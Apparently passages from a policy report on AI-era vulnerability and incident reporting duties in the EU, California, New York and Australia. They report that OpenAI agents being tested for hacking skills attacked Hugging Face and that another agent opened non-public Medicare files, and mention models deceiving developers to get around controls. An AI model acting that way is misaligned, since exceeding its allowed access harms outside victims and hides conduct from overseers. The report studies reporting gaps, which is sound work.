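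In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that AI has undermined the Cyber Resilience Act's trigger for reporting vulnerabilities. Manufacturers generally don't have to report a newly discovered flaw until there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it. He expects automated attacks to become either so common that such evidence exists for nearly every flaw, or so hard to trace that it exists for almost none. He proposes that AI security agents defend products continuously, and he works for a company that develops such agents. The public records that Lbath and colleagues studied don't yet show the change he describes, since known exploitation has stayed fairly steady in 2026.

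Another advantage of the European trigger is that officials mostly receive reports of flaws that somebody is already using and the manufacturer is trying to fix. These are less useful to a spy, and less worth stealing, than the flaws a ministry receives under China's rule, which attackers may not know about. If the EU required a report for every flaw that AI finds, it would build the sort of collection that worries critics of Gold Eagle.

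None of these duties would clearly require a developer to report the patch-exploiting model, because nobody has used it to harm anyone. California comes closest, requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Warner, aims to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

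### Two incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it.

All the AI deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. Counting from 20 July, the European code's five-day deadline would fall on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July if its law had been in force.

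It isn't clear that any of these laws required a report. The attack looks like a serious security breach under the European code, but lawyers could dispute whether the code covers a model that its developer is still testing and has not released in Europe. In California, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills but did not intend them to attack outside companies, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception for tests applies.

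In June another OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and Australia in September. A duty to tell the victim within 72 hours could have made the delay between August and September much shorter, but not the delay between June and August, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the access.

Data protection law didn't fill this gap either. Australia's breach notification scheme requires the organisation holding the personal information to report a breach, but it can't do so if it hasn't noticed the breach. The AI laws in the table require the developer to report to a government office, which may be in a different country from the victim.

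A coordinator could have helped Hugging Face. When a company discloses an attack that looks automated, the coordinator could ask every large developer to search its records for connections to that company's systems. O'Brien and colleagues designed their process to carry information from developers to defenders, but this request would carry it from defenders to developers. Such a request wouldn't have helped with the Medicare files, because the victim hadn't raised an alarm. Only OpenAI had the agent's records, so somebody there would have had to check what the agent had opened.
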